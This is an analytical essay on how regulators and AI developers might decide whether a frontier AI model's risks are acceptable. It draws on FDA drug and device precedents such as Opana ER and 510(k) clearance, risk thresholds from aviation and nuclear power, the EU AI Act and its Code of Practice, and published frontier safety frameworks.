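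People who accept the collectivist test can answer that everyone imposes risks on others all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), which Hansson wrote and later revised, takes this answer seriously and quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how slight a probability of harm violates someone's rights. If every increase in risk violated someone's rights, nobody could drive through a town. Requiring everyone's actual consent would not work either, because any resident could then stop everyone else from driving.

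The entry's proposed solution starts from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. One such reason is a fair exchange of risks, as when a driver endangers other people who may endanger the driver in return. More generally, exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable when society shares out risks and benefits fairly and that person gains from the arrangement.

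This is probably the best reply for AI developers, because people who never open a chatbot may still benefit from new medicines or cheaper services. In the invented example, these benefits would need to be worth only slightly more than $1 a year to each non-user. The developer could also charge each user an extra $10 and compensate the victims in full.

The reply is much weaker for more serious harms, because money cannot compensate people who die in a pandemic the way it can compensate victims of theft. The exchange also has to be equitable. A farmer with no internet access may face the same risk from an engineered virus as a software company's shareholders but receive far less of the benefit. The farmer cannot opt out and, unlike the pedestrian who may also drive, imposes no similar risk on the company.

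Some philosophers use hypothetical consent instead, and ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own position in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer depends on what else they know. John Harsanyi assumed that they would know how many people occupy each position, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected benefit. John Rawls assumed that they would not know the probabilities, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the theft example, Harsanyi's reasoning favours release, while Rawls's focuses on the worst-off victims. The entry expresses doubt that this thought experiment helps much with actual risks, and the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls supports that doubt.

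### How drug regulators came to count harm to people who are not patients

Medicine does not always use the strict individualist test. American law requires a drug to be safe and effective under the conditions in its labelling, but the FDA has some flexibility in what it considers. The National Academies describe several cases in which it looked beyond patients who take a drug as directed:

- **Testosterone gel.** Children suffered serious side effects after touching the treated skin of adults. In 2009 the FDA required a prominent warning and a special safety programme, the first of its kind designed only to protect third parties.
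- **Acetaminophen, also called paracetamol.** In 2011 the FDA announced that it would limit the amount in each dose of prescription products. It cited estimates that overdoses caused 56,000 emergency visits and 456 deaths a year, many of them among people who had not followed the directions.
- **Fentanyl for cancer pain.** Some products come as lozenges or sprays that can kill a child. The FDA considered this danger when it approved them, and it requires doctors to counsel patients on safe storage.

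These precedents mattered for opioids because people often take opioids prescribed for somebody else. In 2017, the committee recommended that the FDA formally consider household members, illegal markets and the wider effects of addiction, both when it approves an opioid and afterwards.

The committee also said that the effects of one drug depend on the others. In its example, a new opioid might cause 500 overdose deaths a year but prevent 5,000 deaths from other opioids, for instance because people switch to it from something more dangerous, so approving it could be excellent policy. This is collectivist weighing, since the 500 people who die may not be among the 5,000 who would otherwise have died. The committee warned that a decision that is best for the whole country might still create unacceptable problems in some regions.

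The FDA acted on similar reasoning with Opana ER, a long-acting opioid. The FDA (2017) recounts that it approved the drug in 2006 for moderate to severe pain that needs continuous treatment. In 2012 the manufacturer, Endo, introduced a version meant to be harder to snort or inject. The FDA would not let Endo describe this version as deterring abuse, because the data did not show that the change would meaningfully reduce abuse.

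People who abused the new version shifted from snorting to injecting it. The FDA linked the injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In March 2017 its outside advisers voted 18–8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in June the agency asked Endo to stop selling it. This was the first time the FDA had moved to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July (Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

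In terms of the formula, the FDA decided that the losses from an unintended use could outweigh the gains from the intended one. Patients who took Opana ER as directed lost access to it because of what other people did. The agency probably found this easier to justify because those patients could take other painkillers.

Two years later, the FDA set out its approach in a draft framework, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019). The agency assesses the benefits and risks of all drugs in their labelled use. For opioids it also considers misuse, addiction, overdose and accidental exposure, both among patients and among others, such as children and visitors in the patient's home. It compares these wider effects with those of the painkillers already available. The FDA says manufacturers should supply data on how people abuse similar drugs, including evidence from online forums and the police. They should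 also consider whether a design that deters one kind of abuse might push people towards a more dangerous one, as happened with Opana ER.

*Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry Entitled "Opioid Analgesic Drugs"*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, called the draft "woefully inadequate" and objected that it mostly listed general factors instead of telling manufacturers which evidence to collect. The FDA's framework, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (May 2026), is still a non-binding draft marked as not for implementation.

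The opioid cases are good evidence that a regulator can count misuse and harm to third parties and still weigh benefits against risks. AI developers therefore cannot dismiss criminal misuse as someone else's responsibility just because they did not intend it. But the FDA starts from a labelled use with a proven benefit, and it has decades of data on how people abuse similar drugs. It also identified the danger of the new Opana ER from injuries that had already happened. A regulator that waited for similar evidence about an AI model might stop a hosted service, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

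### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

A manufacturer can run thousands of pumps until they fail and calculate a failure rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts failure rates based on long and well-documented experience with experts' estimates for a new type of component, which are much less certain and need continuous updating. Estimates of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe are of the less certain kind.

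Suppose a model produces benefits worth $100 billion a year but might contribute to a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is 1%. If experts' estimates of that probability range from 0.01% to 5%, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $500 billion a year, and the net benefit is between +$99 billion and −$400 billion. The experts therefore disagree about whether the model does more good than harm, even though they all think the catastrophe is unlikely in any given year.

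Settling the question by experience would take a long time. Even if the true probability of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be a 60% chance of ten years without one. People could easily mistake those ten years for proof that the model was safe.

Other evidence is limited too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm, and that small changes in a test's wording can alter the results. AI incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, which may favour the most publicised events. Some dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no relevant history.

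Researchers can partly solve this by breaking a disaster into steps that are easier to estimate. For a cyberattack, they might estimate how often criminals try, how often they get into a network, and how much damage they then do. They first estimate each step without AI, then use test results to judge how much a model would help the criminals. The paper describes one group that has done this for nine kinds of cyberattack.

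Estimating an attack's probability by multiplying the estimates for each step works best when there are many past attacks to learn from. It is much less informative for an unprecedented event, because the errors multiply too. If a scenario has five steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final probability could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction.

The method of estimation may also be mistaken. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. Suppose the estimated yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 2%. The overall probability is then about 0.11%, eleven times the original estimate, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

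Device regulators also decide under uncertainty. The FDA approved the Maestro implant after trials that were too small to rule out rare deaths, but it required a further study and could stop sales if patients began to die. Regulators would have learned from the first deaths in time to protect other patients. A catastrophe that affects a whole country might not leave the same opportunity to learn.

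One way to make a decision without agreeing on a probability is to look for an option that does reasonably well across the whole range. *Open Problems* describes a version of this, called robust decision making, that planners use for climate and disaster risks. Suppose that restricting access to the invented model would reduce its yearly benefits to $80 billion and cut the probability of a catastrophe by four-fifths. The net benefits would be:

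| Yearly probability without restrictions | Unrestricted release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +$99 billion | +$79.8 billion | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | +$60 billion | 0 |
| 5% | −$400 billion | −$20 billion | 0 |

Restricted release is never more than about $20 billion worse than the best option in the table, so people who disagree about the probability might still agree on it. This is better than arguing about a single number. But the result depends on how well the restrictions work, which is also uncertain, and whether such techniques suit frontier AI is still largely untested.

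Another approach is to shift the burden of proof to manufacturers. According to the National Academies, the FDA announced in 1977 that it intended to withdraw approval for certain uses of penicillin and tetracycline in livestock because it was concerned that they would make infections in people harder to treat. It then struggled for decades to find conclusive evidence. In 2003 it decided that it had not fully proved the danger but could not conclude that such uses were safe. It told manufacturers of new animal antibiotics to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health".

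An advantage of this approach is that ignorance no longer counts in the product's favour. A manufacturer can study how one antibiotic affects particular bacteria, but a developer would find it much harder to show a reasonable certainty of no harm for a model that people can use for almost anything. A strict version of this rule could therefore keep even very beneficial models off the market.

Even an exact probability might not settle whether a risk is acceptable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second is better under the formula because it has half as many expected deaths, but someone might reasonably prefer the first to avoid a large disaster. If a government counted the invented catastrophe as twice as bad as its cost in dollars, the model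 would break even at a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%.

### Judging unlike risks together

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer judges both the individual risks of a device and its overall residual risk. The overall judgment is manageable because most of the harms are injuries to patients. A general-purpose model, by contrast, could contribute to financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons, a gradual loss of public trust, and privacy violations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge such risks one at a time, and that the criteria for judging them together are often missing or implicit.

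The simplest method is to score each risk and add up the scores, giving more weight to the most important risks. Suppose assessors score two models from 0 to 5 on privacy, fraud and weapons. The first model scores 2 on each, for a total of 6. The second scores 0 on privacy, 0 on fraud and 5 on weapons, for a total of 5. The second model looks safer, although it is the only one with an extreme risk. If the assessors double the weight of weapons, the totals become 8 and 10, and the first model looks safer. The ranking depends on the weights, which no experiment can determine.

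In some industries, an added risk can be acceptable if the company has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much, a principle called "globally at least equivalent". This makes sense for the opioid that causes 500 deaths and prevents 5,000, because both figures count the same kind of harm. It would be much harder to defend a model that made biological weapons easier to build on the ground that it also leaked less personal data.

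Combining risks can also be misleading when they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A single fire could destroy them all, so it would be wrong to multiply these figures and conclude that the chance of all three failing is 1 in a billion.

Barrett and colleagues advise developers to consider correlated failures of this kind across the high-stakes settings where people use a model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different diagnostic tool, and each tool has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten hospitals will have a failure that day, and the others can take their patients. Now suppose all the hospitals rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once. The expected number of failures is still ten, but this situation is far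 more dangerous because a failure leaves no unaffected hospital to take patients.

A defender of the device argument can fairly reply that assessors don't have to reduce the risks to a single score. FDA reviewers weigh very different considerations without a formula, and they do not treat a long list of minor benefits as automatically outweighing a serious danger. Assessors of AI models could likewise record each risk separately, look for common causes and make an overall judgment. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure, so that assessors do not treat a missing number as zero.

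Such a judgment is better than a misleading total, but it doesn't settle whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. European device law requires each risk, as well as the overall risk, to be acceptable. The same rule for AI models would prevent a developer from offsetting a danger of mass deaths with better privacy, but someone would have to set a limit for each serious risk. If that limit depended on the model's benefits, they would again have to compare unlike things and estimate unknown probabilities.

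## Fixed limits on risk

Regulators could set a fixed limit on each serious risk and accept a product only if it stayed below every limit, however useful it was. They would then not have to compare a model's benefits with its harms for every release. European device law already has a rule of this kind for products with no medical benefit to weigh.

### Products without a medical purpose

Some people wear contact lenses only to change the colour of their eyes. These lenses don't treat anything, but they can injure an eye just as corrective lenses can. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers such products because they work like medical devices and carry similar risks (recital 12, reproduced by MedDeviceGuide). It also covers skin fillers, liposuction equipment, lasers for removing hair or tattoos, and machines that stimulate the brain through the skull.

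For products without a medical purpose, section 9 of the regulation's Annex I sets a limit on risk in place of the usual weighing of risks against benefits to the patient. When used as intended, these products must present either no risk or "no more than the maximum acceptable risk related to the product's use", consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. On this wording, a filler manufacturer cannot argue that customers' pleasure in fuller lips makes up for a higher rate of injuries.

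The regulation does not give a figure for the maximum acceptable risk. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022), identify specific risks that manufacturers must analyse and reduce, but manufacturers still set their own criteria for what is acceptable. They must also describe the residual risks clearly enough for consumers to make an informed decision. Manufacturers whose only clinical data come from a similar medical device generally have to run a new clinical investigation.

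Section 9 removes the weighing of benefits but keeps the intended use, so the manufacturer of a tattoo laser can still study the people who will have the treatment and how often the laser burns them. Benefit still matters, because manufacturers of these products must reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. The safest hair-removal laser would be too weak to remove any hair, so a manufacturer that makes a stronger one is assuming that hair removal is worth some risk.

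### What "acceptable" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with a high-risk intended purpose, such as deciding who gets a job or a place at a school. For the high-risk systems, Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", which is close to the wording of device law.

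Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties concerning systemic risk. They must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Article 9 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. ComplexDiscovery reported that, despite the amendment, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose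 models, was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

Lawmakers disagreed about what would make a risk acceptable. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) points out that the Commission took this phrase from device law but left out the definition that refers to the benefit-risk ratio. Read literally, the draft would have required providers to keep adding safeguards regardless of their cost or how much they reduced the system's usefulness.

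Device makers had already faced a strict reading of the phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to how ISO 14971 let manufacturers consider costs. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Manufacturers still weighed costs but now had a reason to hide it, and some consultants advised them to keep their economic calculations in a separate document.

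The European Parliament proposed requiring providers to show that the remaining risk is "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer this version and explain it with the law of negligence. A court that decides whether someone took reasonable care considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much less useful they would have made the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars nearly useless. This approach can also be stricter than reducing risk as far as possible, because a system may still be too dangerous for the benefit it offers after its provider has done everything it can.

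The final requirement in Article 9(5) does not include the word "reasonably" or specify how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that leaving this to providers is open to a serious objection, because engineers would be making value judgments on society's behalf while their employer had a financial interest in the answer. They therefore want regulators and the people affected to take part in the decision.

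The standard meant to help providers comply will not set the level of acceptable risk either. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* presents the draft, prEN 18228, which European standards bodies put out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish in March 2027. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, which it defines as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Providers are to work out these criteria in the context of the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer of a general-purpose model would have trouble basing criteria on an intended purpose.

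The draft does mention one kind of limit that seems to apply regardless of a product's benefits. It counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm, and some of these rights are absolute, meaning nobody may infringe them under any circumstances. But a ban on infringing a right does not set a maximum acceptable probability of infringement.

### How the Code of Practice decides whether to proceed

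Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers acceptable risk.

A developer that signs the code first writes a framework that includes its criteria for accepting risk. For each systemic risk, it normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains why its criteria keep the individual risks and the overall systemic risk acceptable.

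The developer then assesses the model against these criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and that people may get around the safeguards. In an invented example, a tier begins when novices using the model can complete 30% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. In the developer's tests, they complete 22%. After earlier releases, users found better prompts that raised scores by as much as 5 percentage points, and the developer expects its next update to add another 4. The total is 31%, so the developer should treat the model as if it had already reached the tier.

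Under Measure 4.2 of the code, the developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. The developer also sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to proceed and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

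The developer chooses the tiers and has to justify them. The tiers must be "appropriate", but the code does not specify how much risk any of them may allow. Developers must send their frameworks to the AI Office, but the code does not require them to get approval. The risk estimates can also be imprecise, because the code accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate".

The code also gives only limited protection against developers changing the criteria to suit themselves. A developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, but by then it may already know many of the test results. It can revise the framework later if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office could therefore see that a developer had raised a limit just before its model would have exceeded it, but the code does not forbid this outright.

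### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Other industries state their limits as probabilities of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that AI developers and regulators do the same. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of a harm. The paper's examples include:

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
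| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |

In industries that use two limits, such as British nuclear power, the company must usually reduce any risk between them to as low as reasonably practicable. The Dutch rule is deliberately stricter about large accidents. An accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely, so the expected number of deaths from it must be 100 times lower.

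Most regulators seem to have copied these limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits. Many have settled on a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for any individual. They agree much less about disasters. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

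A limit also means little until someone defines what it covers. American regulators once set separate limits for the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If an AI developer divided biological risk into ten scenarios and applied its original limit for the whole risk to each one, it could accept almost ten times as much risk without appearing to change its standard.

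Under the proposal, the developer or, preferably, a regulator sets a risk threshold. The developer then uses a risk model, which describes the paths from a model's abilities to harm, to work out which abilities would push the risk above the threshold. Finally, the developer tests for those abilities.

Suppose the threshold is that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If two groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. If safeguards keep nine out of ten groups from getting any help, the model may raise the chance of success by up to 1 in 2,000 for a group that gets through. The developer would then estimate which test result corresponds to an increase of that size. That result becomes the capability threshold, and a model that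 reaches it needs the safeguards.

In practice, developers have mostly set capability thresholds without the first step. This is understandable, because they can test whether a model gives correct answers about growing a virus but cannot easily test how many people want to start an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues add that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about terrorist groups.

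But a capability threshold not derived from a level of risk may be far too strict or too lenient. Thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may also look equally cautious but allow very different amounts of harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, and using risk thresholds to help set them. They would not let either kind of risk estimate settle a decision by itself until the estimates are more reliable.

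A developer can bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer may argue that the model cannot cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A safety case can show how test results support a conclusion about risk, but someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

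### What developers have committed to

Few developers have stated that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

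None of the companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, again without a probability. Both describe disasters the companies want to prevent, but they are incomplete as limits on risk, like an aviation rule that defined a crash but not how rare crashes must be.

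The companies also set no clear, measurable standards for their safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed. None showed that its capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contained, not how safe the companies are, so a company could score badly despite good unpublished practices or score well while breaking its promises. Their criteria are deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic replaced the policy they scored with a new version in February 2026. The low scores are still good evidence that outsiders could not use most of these frameworks to predict when a company would refuse to release a model.

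xAI's framework illustrates how easily a company can move a limit it has set for itself. A draft included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published the next month, no longer included them. The company may have had a good technical reason for the change, but a limit that disappears when a model passes it offers little protection.

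Legal enforcement could make such changes harder, though it may also encourage vague commitments. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises to stop at a precise threshold takes on a legal risk that one promising to act "as appropriate" largely avoids.

### Does a limit remove the need to know the uses?

A fixed limit on risk reduces how much an assessor needs to know about a model's uses. Calculating the model's net benefit would require knowing about all of them, including the harmless ones, but an assessor checking whether it exceeds a limit on the risk of biological attacks can ignore the millions of people who use it for programming or translation. This large simplification is probably the best reason to prefer limits for general-purpose models. A limit also protects people who never use the model, without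 requiring anyone to show that those people benefit from it.

The assessor still has to know about the harmful uses. In the example with two groups of attackers and no safeguards, the model would be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 20,000. If there were 20 such groups, the permitted increase would be 1 in 200,000. The same model could therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how many groups wanted to misuse it.

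A capability threshold hides this dependence on users because the developer applies it by comparing a test result with a number. If the developer derived that number from a level of risk, the calculation included an estimate of how many people would misuse the model. Otherwise, nobody knows what level of risk the number represents. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use a model, and to update their reports when its use changes materially.

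The acceptable limit also depends on how much a product is used. Aviation regulators can set a limit per flight-hour because they know roughly how much people fly. A similarly strict-sounding limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a chatbot that had a billion conversations a year to cause an average of one catastrophe a year. A yearly limit for each model avoids that problem but doesn't limit the combined risk from several models. If ten developers each released a model that added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack, the models could together add about 1 in 1,000.

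Koessler and colleagues consider the objection that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has too many consequences for its developer to foresee or be responsible for. They reply that the law often holds people responsible for only some of the harm they cause, and that regulators can likewise define which effects count. A limit might cover only single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no other company that could be held accountable. Such a limit might include attacks by criminals who use the model but exclude job losses.

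This makes a limit workable, but it doesn't cover harms that build up gradually or arise in other companies' products, which would need another rule. A developer could also stay below every limit while causing a great deal of harm that the limits don't cover.

A limit makes the number of users almost irrelevant in one situation, when the model lacks the dangerous capability. If a model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon, it makes little difference whether two people or 2,000 ask it to. A developer that can demonstrate this does not need a list of intended uses. But developers lose this argument as models improve, and several could no longer rule out such help in 2025. They then have to rely on safeguards, whose effectiveness depends on who tries to get around them and how often.

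### Can benefits be left out?

A company can apply a risk limit without considering benefits, but whoever sets the limit can hardly ignore them. Koessler and colleagues argue that guidance against considering benefits above an unacceptable level of risk seems to be about applying the limit. When American regulators set safety goals for nuclear power, they compared it with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Maritime regulators used company revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would suit AI badly because a developer's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

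People's right not to have others endanger them cannot justify a limit on its own. That right has to allow exceptions, or nobody could drive through a town. Any limit above zero could be made ten times stricter, and the obvious reason not to do so is that people would lose something valuable. Basing the limit on risks that people already take still depends on benefits, since people accept the risk of driving because cars are useful.

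The best attempt to set a limit without weighing benefits is to choose a risk so low that it hardly adds to the dangers of everyday life, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. This is quite persuasive for a factory that endangers a few hundred neighbours. But if an AI model imposed the same risk on 8 billion people, the expected result would be 8,000 deaths a year. Few people would call that negligible, and whether it was worth accepting would depend on the model's benefits.

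Regulators who set a fixed limit therefore still consider benefits, but they do so once, for a whole class of products, before anyone has a particular product to sell. This prevents a developer from arguing, just before a profitable release, that its model is valuable enough to deserve an exception. The argument for a fixed limit is strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, because overestimating the benefits could then do the most damage.

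A fixed limit can give bad results for unusual products. Suppose the limit is 100 expected deaths a year. A model that causes 90 and only generates amusing pictures would pass, while a model that causes 110 but prevents 5,000 by speeding up medical research would fail. A regulator could avoid the first result by also requiring developers to reduce risks below the limit where practicable. It could avoid the second only by making an exception based on the model's benefits.

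Koessler and colleagues allow for such exceptions by letting a developer keep a capability threshold that seems to permit too much risk if the abilities in question are beneficial enough. This is sensible while risk estimates are so unreliable, but it lets the developer make a judgment that the limit was supposed to rule out. They argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on the public. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers set the limits themselves.

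## Comparing a product's risk with what is already available

To apply a fixed limit, an assessor has to estimate how much harm a model might cause, and estimates for rare disasters are poor. Judging whether one product is more dangerous than another is often easier, so a regulator or developer could accept a new product if it adds little or no risk beyond that of products people can already use. The FDA lets most new medical devices onto the market under a rule of this kind, and several AI developers have included versions of it in their safety policies.

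### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to a chosen baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI systems that replace an existing process. An organisation may not know how often the old process gets the right answer, perhaps because the outcomes take years to appear, but it can still compare the AI system with the old process.

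Developers use at least four baselines:

- **A world without modern AI.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, takes this approach to biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.
- **The company's previous model.** The developer asks what the new version adds to the one its customers already have.
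- **Competitors' models.** The developer asks what its model adds to those that other companies have released.
- **Human performance.** The developer compares the model with people doing the same task. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these comparisons need more rigour and transparency to be meaningful.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of laboratory planning tasks with an internet search, 30% with a company's previous model, 34% with a rival's model and 35% with the company's new one. Experts complete 60%. Novices using the new model then score 25 percentage points higher than with an internet search, 5 higher than with the previous model and 1 higher than with the rival's, but 25 lower than the experts. A developer that reported only one of these differences could make the new model look alarming or harmless,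 depending on which one it chose.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but want developers to express it as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Researchers can estimate the baseline for cyberattacks from past incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no such baseline for people losing control of an AI system. The marginal risk of that disaster, compared with a world without AI, is the whole risk.

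### How the FDA clears a device by comparison

Section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of most moderate-risk devices to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they start selling. The FDA then decides whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate. Its 2014 guidance on the 510(k) programme sets out the steps:

1. The predicate must be legally on the market. It can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, when the modern device law took effect, or one that the FDA has since cleared.
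2. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
3. If the two also have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source, they are equivalent.
4. If the characteristics differ, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the device is not equivalent.
5. If they don't, the manufacturer must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

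An infusion pump with a new type of battery might pass. Reviewers would ask whether the battery lasts long enough and stays cool, as they would for any battery-powered pump, and bench tests can show whether it does. A pump that measured a patient's blood and chose the drug by itself would raise a question that didn't arise with the older pump, which is whether it chooses well, so its manufacturer would have to take another route, such as premarket approval.

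The FDA does not usually weigh the device's benefits against its risks from scratch. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as focused on "equivalence, not safety". However, under 2018 FDA guidance, if a device uses different technology from the predicate and is both riskier and more beneficial, reviewers may weigh the added risk against the added benefit. They still measure both changes relative to the predicate and do not assess whether either device's benefits outweigh its risks overall.

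Most devices reach the American market this way. In 2017, the FDA cleared 3,173 devices through this route, or 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year. Most applications contain no clinical data.

### Chains of small changes

Once the FDA clears a device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate. Each device in a chain of predicates may be almost the same as the one before it, but the last can be very different from the first. Suppose each new version causes 5% more injuries than its predecessor, a difference too small for the tests to detect. After 15 versions the injury rate has doubled, but every comparison was favourable because each version was compared only with its predecessor.

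*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of older devices behind DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. The chain included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. Power morcellators and transvaginal mesh also reached the market by comparison with older devices.

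The Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, reviewed the process at the FDA's request. Its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, noted that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the devices on sale before 1976, so a device could be equivalent to one of them without being safe. The committee concluded that the process could not become a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness while the law based it on equivalence, and recommended replacing it with a system that combined evidence from before and after a device goes on sale. The committee did not conclude that the cleared devices were generally dangerous.

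A predicate normally remains valid after its manufacturer recalls it, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that were subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a serious recall of its own.

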